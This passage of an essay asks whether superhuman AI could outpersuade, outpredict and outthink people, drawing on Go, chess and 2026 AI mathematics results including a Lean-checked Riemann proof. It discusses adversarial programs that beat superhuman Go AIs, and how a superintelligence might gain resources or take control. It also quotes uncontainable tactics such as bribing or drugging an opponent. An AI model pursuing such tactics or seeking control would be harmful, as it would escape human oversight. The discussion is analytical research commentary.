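Even so, the results are strong evidence that trained people are not near the limit of persuasion in general. If they were, nothing could have moved opinion 50% further than the debaters did, even briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction remains largely untested, because giving away part of an unexpected pound is hardly acting against one's own interests. They had already discounted an earlier experiment of this kind in their essay because people often give to charity anyway. A fairer test would compare how often an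 AI and a skilled con artist could talk people out of their savings, but nobody could run it ethically.

### Chollet's bound

Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a ball that can only get so round depends on his definition of intelligence. In posts from March 2026, quoted in Asia Times, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is roughly how much skill a mind gains from a given amount of experience. A mind that has learned everything its experience could teach it has reached that bound, and Chollet thinks clever people are close to it but not quite there.

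Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person if the subject were where to go for lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better at choosing lunch than a fairly smart ordinary person.

Chollet may be right that the ratio has a limit, but a system can still achieve more by using more resources. A ship's engine does far more work than an equally efficient moped engine because it burns more fuel. Language models train on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, so they can end up knowing more than a person even if they learn much less from each page. Smith's main reply is also about quantity. The supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, but a company can run more copies of an AI by building another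 data centre, and this would matter even if no copy were cleverer than a person.

Chollet replies that people can get most of these advantages from tools. In the persuasion experiments, a debater with a tool that wrote 300 well-informed words in a second could probably have matched the AI, but the tool would have done most of the persuading. Whether that counts as a person keeping up is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction matters in practice if the person no longer has time to read what the tool writes.

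*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tried to measure the diminishing returns of longer searches directly, using the chess program Stockfish. For each of 100 unfinished games, Stockfish searched about 17 billion positions to find the three best moves. The paper then measured how often shorter searches picked one of those moves. A search of a billion positions did so hardly more often than one of eight million.

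The experiment used Stockfish's own longer search as the standard, so it shows where Stockfish levels off. Chess might still have room for much better play, even though the result makes it look close to its limit. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match.

The paper also concedes that small advantages can decide contests. It estimates that a player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games. Small advantages also add up over many repetitions when luck plays a large part in each one. A trader who wins 52% of even-money bets can expect 400 more wins than losses after 10,000 bets, and luck would rarely change that by more than 200.

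Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't account for the gains from acting on many forecasts. Even if irreducible error keeps each forecast only slightly better than a person's, someone who can act on thousands of them may still gain a great deal. Kahneman and Klein made a related point about poker and warfare, where good decisions reliably improve the odds even though the outcome stays uncertain.

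### Intelligence without resources

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that intelligence often matters less than the resources each side has. He imagines playing chess against a mind a hundred times smarter than any human. If it starts with only its king and pawns, he says, even a casual player can easily beat it, because there is no winning plan for it to find. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for great human players to beat it consistently. He concludes that a lone superintelligence could not conquer the world, because humanity would start with nearly all the resources.

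Hoel is right that intelligence and resources are different, and that a large enough advantage in resources can beat any amount of intelligence. The size of the advantage needed varies. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight, so skill can make up for some missing pieces.

Chess also gives players few ways to gain material beyond what they start with, whereas people outside games regularly use skill to gain resources. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. It was one of the best returns in Kalshi's history, so luck probably helped. Another AI forecasting company, FutureSearch, had made a more typical 6% on $100,000 since June. Even modest returns compound, so a system that starts with few resources may gain many more.

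Hoel asks how a machine that can't predict next week's weather could conquer the world. One of his readers replied that a plan doesn't need a weather forecast if it works in any weather. Another reader thought people were more likely to hand over control voluntarily, because a machine's decisions would be so much better than their own. If so, Hoel's chess game still shows that people can limit what a very intelligent system achieves by limiting what they give it, but this won't protect them once they have handed over control.

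### Superhuman and still beatable

A system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a moderately good player would avoid. The best-known case comes from Go. In this game, two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. By 2022, the program KataGo was stronger than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained another program solely to beat it. Their program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it could look for that copy's weaknesses without learning to play Go well in general.

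*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reported that an adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

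The weakness was hard to fix. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had trained it on positions that contained the trap. The researchers repeatedly attacked and retrained it, and also built a Go program with a different type of neural network. Both kinds of retraining helped against attacks the programs had already met, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against the repeatedly retrained one and 78% against the new network.

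These results are good evidence that a high average level of skill doesn't guarantee competence in every situation, but weaker evidence that people could rely on such gaps to defend themselves. Pelrine could win because a computer had already found the trick by playing an enormous number of games against a copy of the system that never changed. An opponent that kept learning, or that nobody could practise against, would be much harder to exploit.

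People may have similar weaknesses, which someone could search for in much the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues have released only 24 example conversations from their persuasion experiments. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow them to share the rest, partly because transcripts that record how far each person's opinion moved could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

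## Can people understand what machines have discovered?

Philosophers who argued about cognitive closure had to imagine minds with ideas beyond ours. Researchers can now examine real cases, because programs play Go and chess better than anyone alive, and in 2026 AI systems settled mathematical questions that people had failed to settle for generations. In each case, people can study the machine's work and try to understand it.

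### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where most professionals would have thought it wasteful. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won that game, and won the match four games to one. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the move took Lee and the commentators completely by surprise, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge only a machine had.

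But people can be surprised by something and still understand it. Nobody had thought of the move, but once it was played, professionals could see that it gave up some territory at the side in return for influence over the centre, and they began to play similar moves.

In a 2023 paper in PNAS, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each player's chance of winning after the move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals began to choose significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played previously unrecorded moves, and those new moves tended to be better.

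Some of this is probably memorization. A professional can learn the openings a program plays most often without knowing why they work, and a move learned from the program still counts as new the first time a person plays it. But memorized moves only help early in a game of Go, because the game soon reaches a position nobody has seen before, and the player then has to rely on whatever she has understood.

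### Lessons for grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to transfer knowledge to people from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that explores the moves that might follow. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so a position can contain more or less of that concept.

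To find a concept, the researchers compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one it had rejected, and looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher. Many directions usually met this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. For example, they would choose (0, 3, 0), which has a total of 3, over (2, −2, 1), which has a total of 5. This rule tends to leave most entries at zero, which removes irrelevant information.

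They then discarded most of the concepts they had found. A novelty filter kept only those containing information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. A teachability filter kept only those that another AI agent could learn and use if it didn't already know them.

In the test, four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried more positions of the same kind. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row so that its pieces can regroup on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

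This is encouraging, but four players is a very small sample. All of them had the lesson, so there was no comparison group to show how much grandmasters improve just by practising on such positions. The scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero, and a player might learn to guess its moves without getting much better at chess.

The teachability filter matters more for closure. If AlphaZero had concepts that no person could learn, the filter would probably have removed many of them before a grandmaster saw them. So the experiment is decent evidence that people can learn some of a machine's new ideas, but no evidence that they can learn the rest.

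The ideas that survived don't seem especially alien. Schut and colleagues say that these ideas often combine ordinary chess concepts in ways that break the usual human principles. They suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which kind of position, while AlphaZero has no such habits. The researchers never put the new concepts into words. They relied on the grandmasters to learn them from examples, and the grandmasters' comments suggested that they appreciated the plans.

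### A counterexample you can check by hand

Mathematics is a harder test than chess because mathematicians usually want to know why something is true, not just acquire a skill they can't explain. The AI results of 2026 range from very easy to very hard to understand, and one of the easiest concerns the Jacobian conjecture.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a few numbers and turn them into the same number of new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Here is one:

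(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The map (x, y) → (x + y², y) is easy to undo. If the new numbers are u and v, then y = v and x = u − v², so another polynomial map takes you back. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the area around each point. It is 1 everywhere for this map, but for (x, y) → (x², y) it is 2x, which varies and is zero when x is zero. No map can undo the second one, because it sends both (3, y) and (−3, y) to (9, y).

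In 1939 the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. A counterexample that appeared in July 2026 showed that the answer is no. La Nación's *Un matemático de Anthropic dice que demostró la Hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) credits the counterexample to Alpöge and Claude.

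The counterexample is a short formula that a mathematics student can check without trusting anybody. The student works out the determinant and confirms that all the variables cancel, then puts in two different points and confirms that they give the same output. (When complex numbers are allowed, every counterexample must have two such points.)

It doesn't follow that the student knows why the conjecture is false. In 1769 Leonhard Euler guessed that a fifth power could never be the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that

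27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so Euler was wrong, but the sum doesn't show why. A small counterexample is at least easy to study. Mathematicians can change one term at a time to see which ones matter, and look for similar counterexamples.

### A readable proof that taught people little

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must always stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call blow-up. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of blow-up. Thousands of OpenAI's AI agents had worked on the problem together for four days, according to The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics*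 (2026).

The written proof is 166 pages long. That isn't unusual, since Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was about 130. The ideas weren't especially unfamiliar either. The Straits Times reports that the agents mostly followed an approach two Spanish researchers had developed, and Benjamin Antieau, a mathematician at Northwestern University, said people had worked on that approach for many years.

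Experts nevertheless found it hard to learn much from the proof. In a post quoted by The Straits Times, Terence Tao wrote that solving the problem this way had deprived mathematicians of much of what they normally gain from the search, such as insights, collaborations and new problems to work on. Someone who works on a problem for ten years learns which attempts fail and why, and a good paper passes some of this on. If a machine tries thousands of things in four days and writes up only the one that worked, readers get a list of correct steps and little sense of which ones matter. This is a serious failure of exposition, but it gives no reason to think that people lack the concepts to understand the proof.

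OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, the proof assistant, which should have settled whether the written argument was right. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. They argue that when an AI translates a proof into Lean, a successful check may provide no evidence about the original argument.

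A correct Lean proof can establish a theorem while the document people read to find out why it is true contains a different argument, possibly a bad one. Similarly, a pupil might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and get 1/4. A calculator confirms that answer, but her method is wrong. The same method turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is far too big.

A stronger Navier–Stokes result followed on 20 November, when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced blow-up with no outside force acting on the fluid. Torres reports that Tao ranked three claims from that day by how well people had digested them. The best digested was a readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Next came the new Navier–Stokes proof, which was readable but incomplete, and last was a proof that existed only in Lean.

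### The Riemann Hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion, and a standard formula estimates this count with an error of only 38,263. The Riemann Hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much more than the square root of the number you are counting up to. For a trillion, it implies an error of at most about 1.1 million, and it implies a similar limit for numbers so large that no computer could count the primes below them.

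The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is about the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put all those other zeros on one straight line.

Alpöge says little about how the proof works in his four-page announcement, but in a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says the argument developed from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation could have, Stepanov built a polynomial that was zero several times over at every solution, in the sense that (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero five times at each solution,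 there can be at most 20 solutions.

You differentiate to find out whether a zero is repeated, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says Claude found a substitute, imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using √X lifts to count primes up to X, so counting up to a trillion takes a million lifts. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The difficulty is in understanding everything needed to make the chain work. Its length need not make it hard to understand if each lift works much like the one before.

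According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), volunteers who unpacked the code counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in roughly 17 million lines, with no comments. At 50 lines a page, the code would fill 340,000 pages, and someone reading ten pages a day would need 93 years to finish it.

The 17 million lines are real, but many reports gave another figure that Alpöge meant as a joke. His announcement said that written versions of the proof had passed 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he said three days later that he had been joking and had not expected anyone to take it literally.

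### What the computers checked

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business. The check also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. Alpöge announced his proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which would be a good reason for suspicion if anyone had to take the company's word that the proof was correct.

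A Lean file can still mislead people by proving something slightly different from what its author claims, or by relying on a bug. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its shared library of mathematics, answered them for the announced proof within a day.

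| Buzzard's question | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | The proof uses the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had reviewed |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools found an exact match |
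| Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? | Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

On the first question, Alpöge did not write the statement that he and Claude proved. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before the proof existed. It states, roughly, that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The statement is short enough for an expert to read several times, and Maier reports that people did. Few tasks outside mathematics have a goal that fits into one exact sentence.

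Volunteers also searched the code for "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, and found none. The main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two of the independent checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). More generally, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

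A few of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, including part of the official one Buzzard had said he was waiting for, but none had rejected the proof. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes how many people spread one woman's claim to have debunked the proof, though experts said everything had held up.

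The Riemann proof is almost certainly correct. The Kepler conjecture, which holds that equal spheres can't be packed more tightly than the way greengrocers stack oranges, took much longer to check. Xataka recounts that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, and twelve referees spent four years on it before declaring themselves 99% sure. In 2003 Hales started a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014. The Riemann proof went through a comparable check in about a day.

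The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Diario TI's *Un matemático de Anthropic y Claude prueban la hipótesis de Riemann* notes that their statement takes no position on the generalised version. Alpöge's code also contains four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern how primes are distributed among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Maier reports that these also compiled and need no extra axioms, so they are probably right. They don't cover the wider families of functions that mathematicians often include in the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge expects to reach a further extension with more time but has not claimed to have proved it.

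### A proof nobody can explain

According to Maier, nobody can yet explain the argument from beginning to end, including Alpöge. By his own account, Alpöge chose the general approach and guided the work for months, but Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of the subject and had far outpaced him near the end. He wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

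The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects reactions from several mathematicians who were unhappy about this. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release garbled, and Stanford's Brian Conrad thought it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it. They have a point, since Alpöge could have spent a year on an explanation first. But a secret proof would have helped nobody, and publishing the code let others start working on it.

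The Lean proof works, but nobody can yet say how. Another proof of the same hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, appeared that day with almost the opposite problem. An expert can read it and see what Masullo is trying to do, but nobody knows whether it can be made to work. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft, which Masullo had written without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil released it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. By 25 November Masullo was saying that the draft was far from ready, according to thezvi.

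A readable account of the Lean proof is still some way off. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in early December that no journal had published a complete one. Alpöge plans talks and a written exposition, and Techno-Science says that other researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. The proof appears to draw on mathematics that people invented, though few know all of it well. Early reviewers say a central idea is to extend to whole numbers some methods from the Weil conjectures, a set of related results that mathematicians proved in the 20th century. Torres reports that Tao's first impression was that the argument uses much of the Langlands program, a large network of links between number theory and other fields.

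An earlier result about the zeta function suggests how the work might go. In August Claude raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the argument and worked out how it related to earlier research. They also wrote a paper about it, according to Diario TI. That result was much smaller, but it shows that people can understand this sort of work when they try.

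### Using a result without understanding it

The economist Campante, in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, asks what use knowledge is if people can't understand it well enough to apply it. A theorem can still be quite useful in that case. Thousands of published results begin by assuming the Riemann Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, those results hold too, even if the mathematicians who proved them know nothing about theta lifts.

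This has already happened inside Lean. Take a number n and add up everything that divides it, including 1 and n itself. Robin's inequality says that for every n above 5,040 the total is less than

e^γ × n × ln ln n

where e^γ is about 1.781 and ln is the natural logarithm. For 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312 and the bound is about 39,877, so the inequality holds, though not by much. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality was equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, and somebody had already put that fact into Lean. Maier reports that volunteers joined the two pieces, and the combined proof passed the same kind of check. They used the 17 million lines as a sealed box.

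This works because a theorem states exactly what it guarantees. But nobody can learn from a sealed box which of its methods would solve a different problem. In a 1994 essay quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, regardless of how many theorems they prove. By that standard, the Riemann proof has achieved little so far. Campante expects experts who can explain what AI has done to become more valuable as a result.

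### Is it beyond people, or just badly written?

Most of the evidence suggests that the Riemann proof is hard to understand because it is badly written and very long. Alpöge concedes that the code is "full of garbage" and says he should have cleaned it up. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports that he expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary. He has always thought the hypothesis should have a fairly simple proof, and that if the work runs into many real difficulties, mathematicians may still be missing the right definitions. He may be wrong about that, but he has little reason to make his own proof sound worse than it is.

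The length of a formal proof is also a poor guide to the length of its explanation. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. If mathematicians eventually explained the Riemann proof in 1,000 pages of 50 lines each, the present code would be 340 times as long as the explanation. Working through a thousand-page proof is very hard, but Conrad was willing to spend months on Masullo's, which is nearly that long.

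Putting a proof into Lean can help people understand it. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, challenged the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he wasn't completely sure of the argument. They succeeded, and Scholze wrote that the exercise had helped him see what made the proof work. But in that case people wrote the Lean code and had to understand each part as they went.

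Closure in McGinn's sense looks unlikely here, because the Riemann code doesn't seem to need any concepts that people can't form. All its terms are defined, step by step, from mathematics that people had already put into Mathlib. With enough patience, a graduate student could work out what any line means, which gives some support to the view that people are universal explainers. But this doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the whole, just as someone could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still not know why it produced a particular word.

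A proof may also have no short explanation. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all share a colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. The proof that it becomes impossible filled 200 terabytes, thousands of times more than the Riemann proof. Mathematicians understand the method, a cleverly organised search through cases. Nobody knows why the limit is 7,825, and perhaps there is no reason beyond the cases themselves.

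Logic shows that some statements that fit on one line have proofs, but none that a person could read in a lifetime. Suppose a formula took the length of any theorem and gave an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then find out whether any statement had a proof by trying every text up to that limit. Turing's work implies that no computer can do this for the standard axioms of mathematics, so whatever formula we choose, some theorems have only longer proofs. This would limit a superintelligence too, though it could get through longer proofs if it read faster. Nobody has shown that the Riemann Hypothesis is one of these statements, and this seems less likely because its proof rests on methods people already know.

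These examples are also poor tests of closure. People chose the Jacobian, Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems because they understood the questions and cared about the answers. If a machine found a truth that involved concepts no person has, nobody would have asked for it and no newspaper would report it. The chess experiment used a filter to remove ideas of this kind, and mathematics filters them out informally.

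A more immediate problem is that machines now discover things faster than people can digest them. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks for the final push on the Riemann Hypothesis. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?* (2026) mentions Tao's point that a human collaborator could help people digest the work. Readers can at least ask Alpöge what he was trying to do. Most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article that Torres cites, so they may have no human author who knows the argument from having worked it out. When Buzzard published his four questions in November, nobody had yet tested many of those results against the last two.

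## Can people predict what a more intelligent system will do?

Mathematicians can take years to understand a proof because the proof doesn't act while they study it. A system that acts in the world may not give people that much time, so they would want to predict what it will do. Step 4 of the argument is that people can't do this if the system is much more intelligent than they are. The usual case for step 4 comes from chess, which strongly supports the claim that people can't predict individual moves but gives much weaker support for the claim that they can't predict results.

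### Copying a stronger player

According to Vinge's principle, people can't predict the exact actions of an agent more intelligent than they are in the domain in question. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If an amateur could always predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move it would make in her position. She can't play that well, so she can't always predict its moves.

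Copying a grandmaster's moves would be enough to play as well as one. In an old trick, an amateur plays two grandmasters by post, with White against one and Black against the other, and sends each grandmaster's moves to the other. She is certain to score one point out of two, even if all she knows about chess is how to write down a move.

Arbital applies the principle only to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses, and only to people without machine aid. The second restriction addresses a reader's objection, posted under the entry, that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get every move right. This is possible in principle, but it would take far too long to predict a move during a game. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a minute would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce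 three minutes of its search.

The principle is also consistent with predicting many of the moves. If White has just taken a queen and Black can take back, most people will guess Black's next move.

### Predicting the result without the moves

People who can't predict a stronger player's moves can often predict the result, and the stronger the player is, the more confident they can be. Being unsure of an agent's next action but confident of the result it will bring about is called Vingean uncertainty.

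Chess ratings put numbers on it. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points above her opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For equal players this gives 0.5. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and 1/1.01 is about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the stronger player can expect about 99 points.

Suppose an observer tries to predict 40 of the stronger player's moves, and has a 0.6 probability of getting each one right, regardless of how she did on the others. She will get about 24 right. Her chance of getting all 40 right is 0.6^40, or about one in 750 million. But she could have predicted the winner before the game began, and she would almost certainly have been right.

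A thought experiment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, isolates what an observer knows about a strong chess player. It adds a second, random player who picks moves using the probabilities she forecasts for the strong player, so if she gives a move a 60% chance, the random player makes it 60% of the time. She has the same forecast of the next move for both players but a different forecast of the result. If on every turn she gives a total of 2% to moves that seem to throw away the queen, the random player has about a 55% chance of making at least one of them over 40 turns, and would probably lose after doing so. If the strong player makes such a move, she should suspect a trap she has overlooked.

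The strong player chooses moves for their results, and the observer relies on this even though she can't foresee those results. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of an online supplement to a book that warns against building one, gives the same account of the chess engine Stockfish. The rules of chess determine the result of every sequence of moves, but nobody can work through all the sequences. A surprising move from a much stronger player is therefore evidence about the sequences people haven't worked through.

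People can predict the result a system will produce without predicting its actions, even when the system is as simple as a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 19°C can predict that the room will be at about that temperature tonight, but not when the heating will come on. That depends on the weather and on who opens a window. Her forecast fails if somebody leaves the front door open in January, because the heater isn't powerful enough to replace the lost heat.

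Forecasts about a superintelligence could fail in similar ways. Skill doesn't help anyone at a fair roulette wheel, and chaos can make some results impossible for any mind to predict. Results also depend on the opponent. The Elo formula gives two equally strong players an expected score of 0.5 each, however strong they are. If several superintelligences had conflicting goals, people could be sure that each was formidable and still not know which would prevail.

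### Strategies nobody thought of

Someone watching chess can list every legal move, but outside games, people may not think of the winning move at all. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use there. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but a less capable system can also surprise people by searching through possibilities that they find hard to explore.

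*Rich domain*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, alludes to a well-known case. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a steady oscillation. One successful circuit worked as a radio, picking up an oscillation from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Any electronics student understood circuits better than the evolutionary program did, but few would have thought of this solution.

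In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. Arbital's example is an 11th-century reader who is shown the blueprint of an air conditioner and does not recognise it as a way to cool her house. She might have thought of running river water over the house's surfaces, but she would not have thought of an air conditioner.

The LessWrong definition of strong uncontainability covers only people who haven't been told the relevant background facts. It is therefore a much milder condition than cognitive closure, though someone who has to guess the strategy today is no better off. It also can't hold in every domain, since a formal game of noughts and crosses has no hidden facts to exploit.

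Uncontainability is most likely in what the Alignment Forum calls rich domains. A domain is rich to the extent that its possibilities are too numerous and irregular for people to search, and its known rules don't let them exclude particular events with certainty. Chess on paper has only the first property, because people can't search every possibility but can be certain that a bishop will never leave squares of its own colour. A chess match in a real room has both. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists extra ways to win such a match, such as annoying the opponent, bribing him with candy, drugging him, or switching the pieces while he isn't looking.

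The entry bases its title on the claim that most things in the real world affect many others. But an effect is only useful to an agent that can control it. The entry notes that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but says it is doubtful that an AI could use this. Physics also lets people rule out some events. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Arbital's example that a chemist, however clever, should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. So people can predict some things a superintelligence won't do in a laboratory, even though they can't list everything it might do.

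Yampolskiy also quotes a historical argument for strong uncontainability. The argument is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, and that ours is very unlikely to be the first generation to know all the true laws of the universe. Its strength depends on the subject. It is persuasive about human psychology, where people keep finding new ways to fool each other, but much less so about the chemistry of lead.

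### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy goes further and offers a proof that superintelligent systems are unpredictable. By this he means that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is the copying argument in a more general form:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
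2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. So she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But by definition no person is, so she can't predict its decisions.

The contradiction arises only if the forecaster predicts every decision correctly. Someone who predicted nine in ten might still be far less capable than the machine, because the one they missed could be the winning decision. Yampolskiy accepts this, and says that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical predictions that do better than chance.

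Step 3 also doesn't account for time and tools. Someone who took 70,000 years to reproduce one of Deep Blue's decisions would not be as good at chess in any useful sense. Many of a superintelligence's decisions would also be easy to predict, such as its answer to seven times eight, which would presumably be 56.

People can sometimes predict the broad outline of a process but not its details. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. For some automata, the only way to learn the state of every cell after a million steps seems to be to run all million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that people can still predict the broad behavior of some of these by grouping the cells into blocks and ignoring the details inside each block.

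Designers can also make a system predictable in ways they choose. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know its next move, but they knew it would be legal, because they had written the program to choose among legal moves. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes research on how an agent could approve the design of a more intelligent successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. The agent may reason about the successor's actions only in general terms, concluding, for instance, that every move will be legal but not that the next one will be a knight move.

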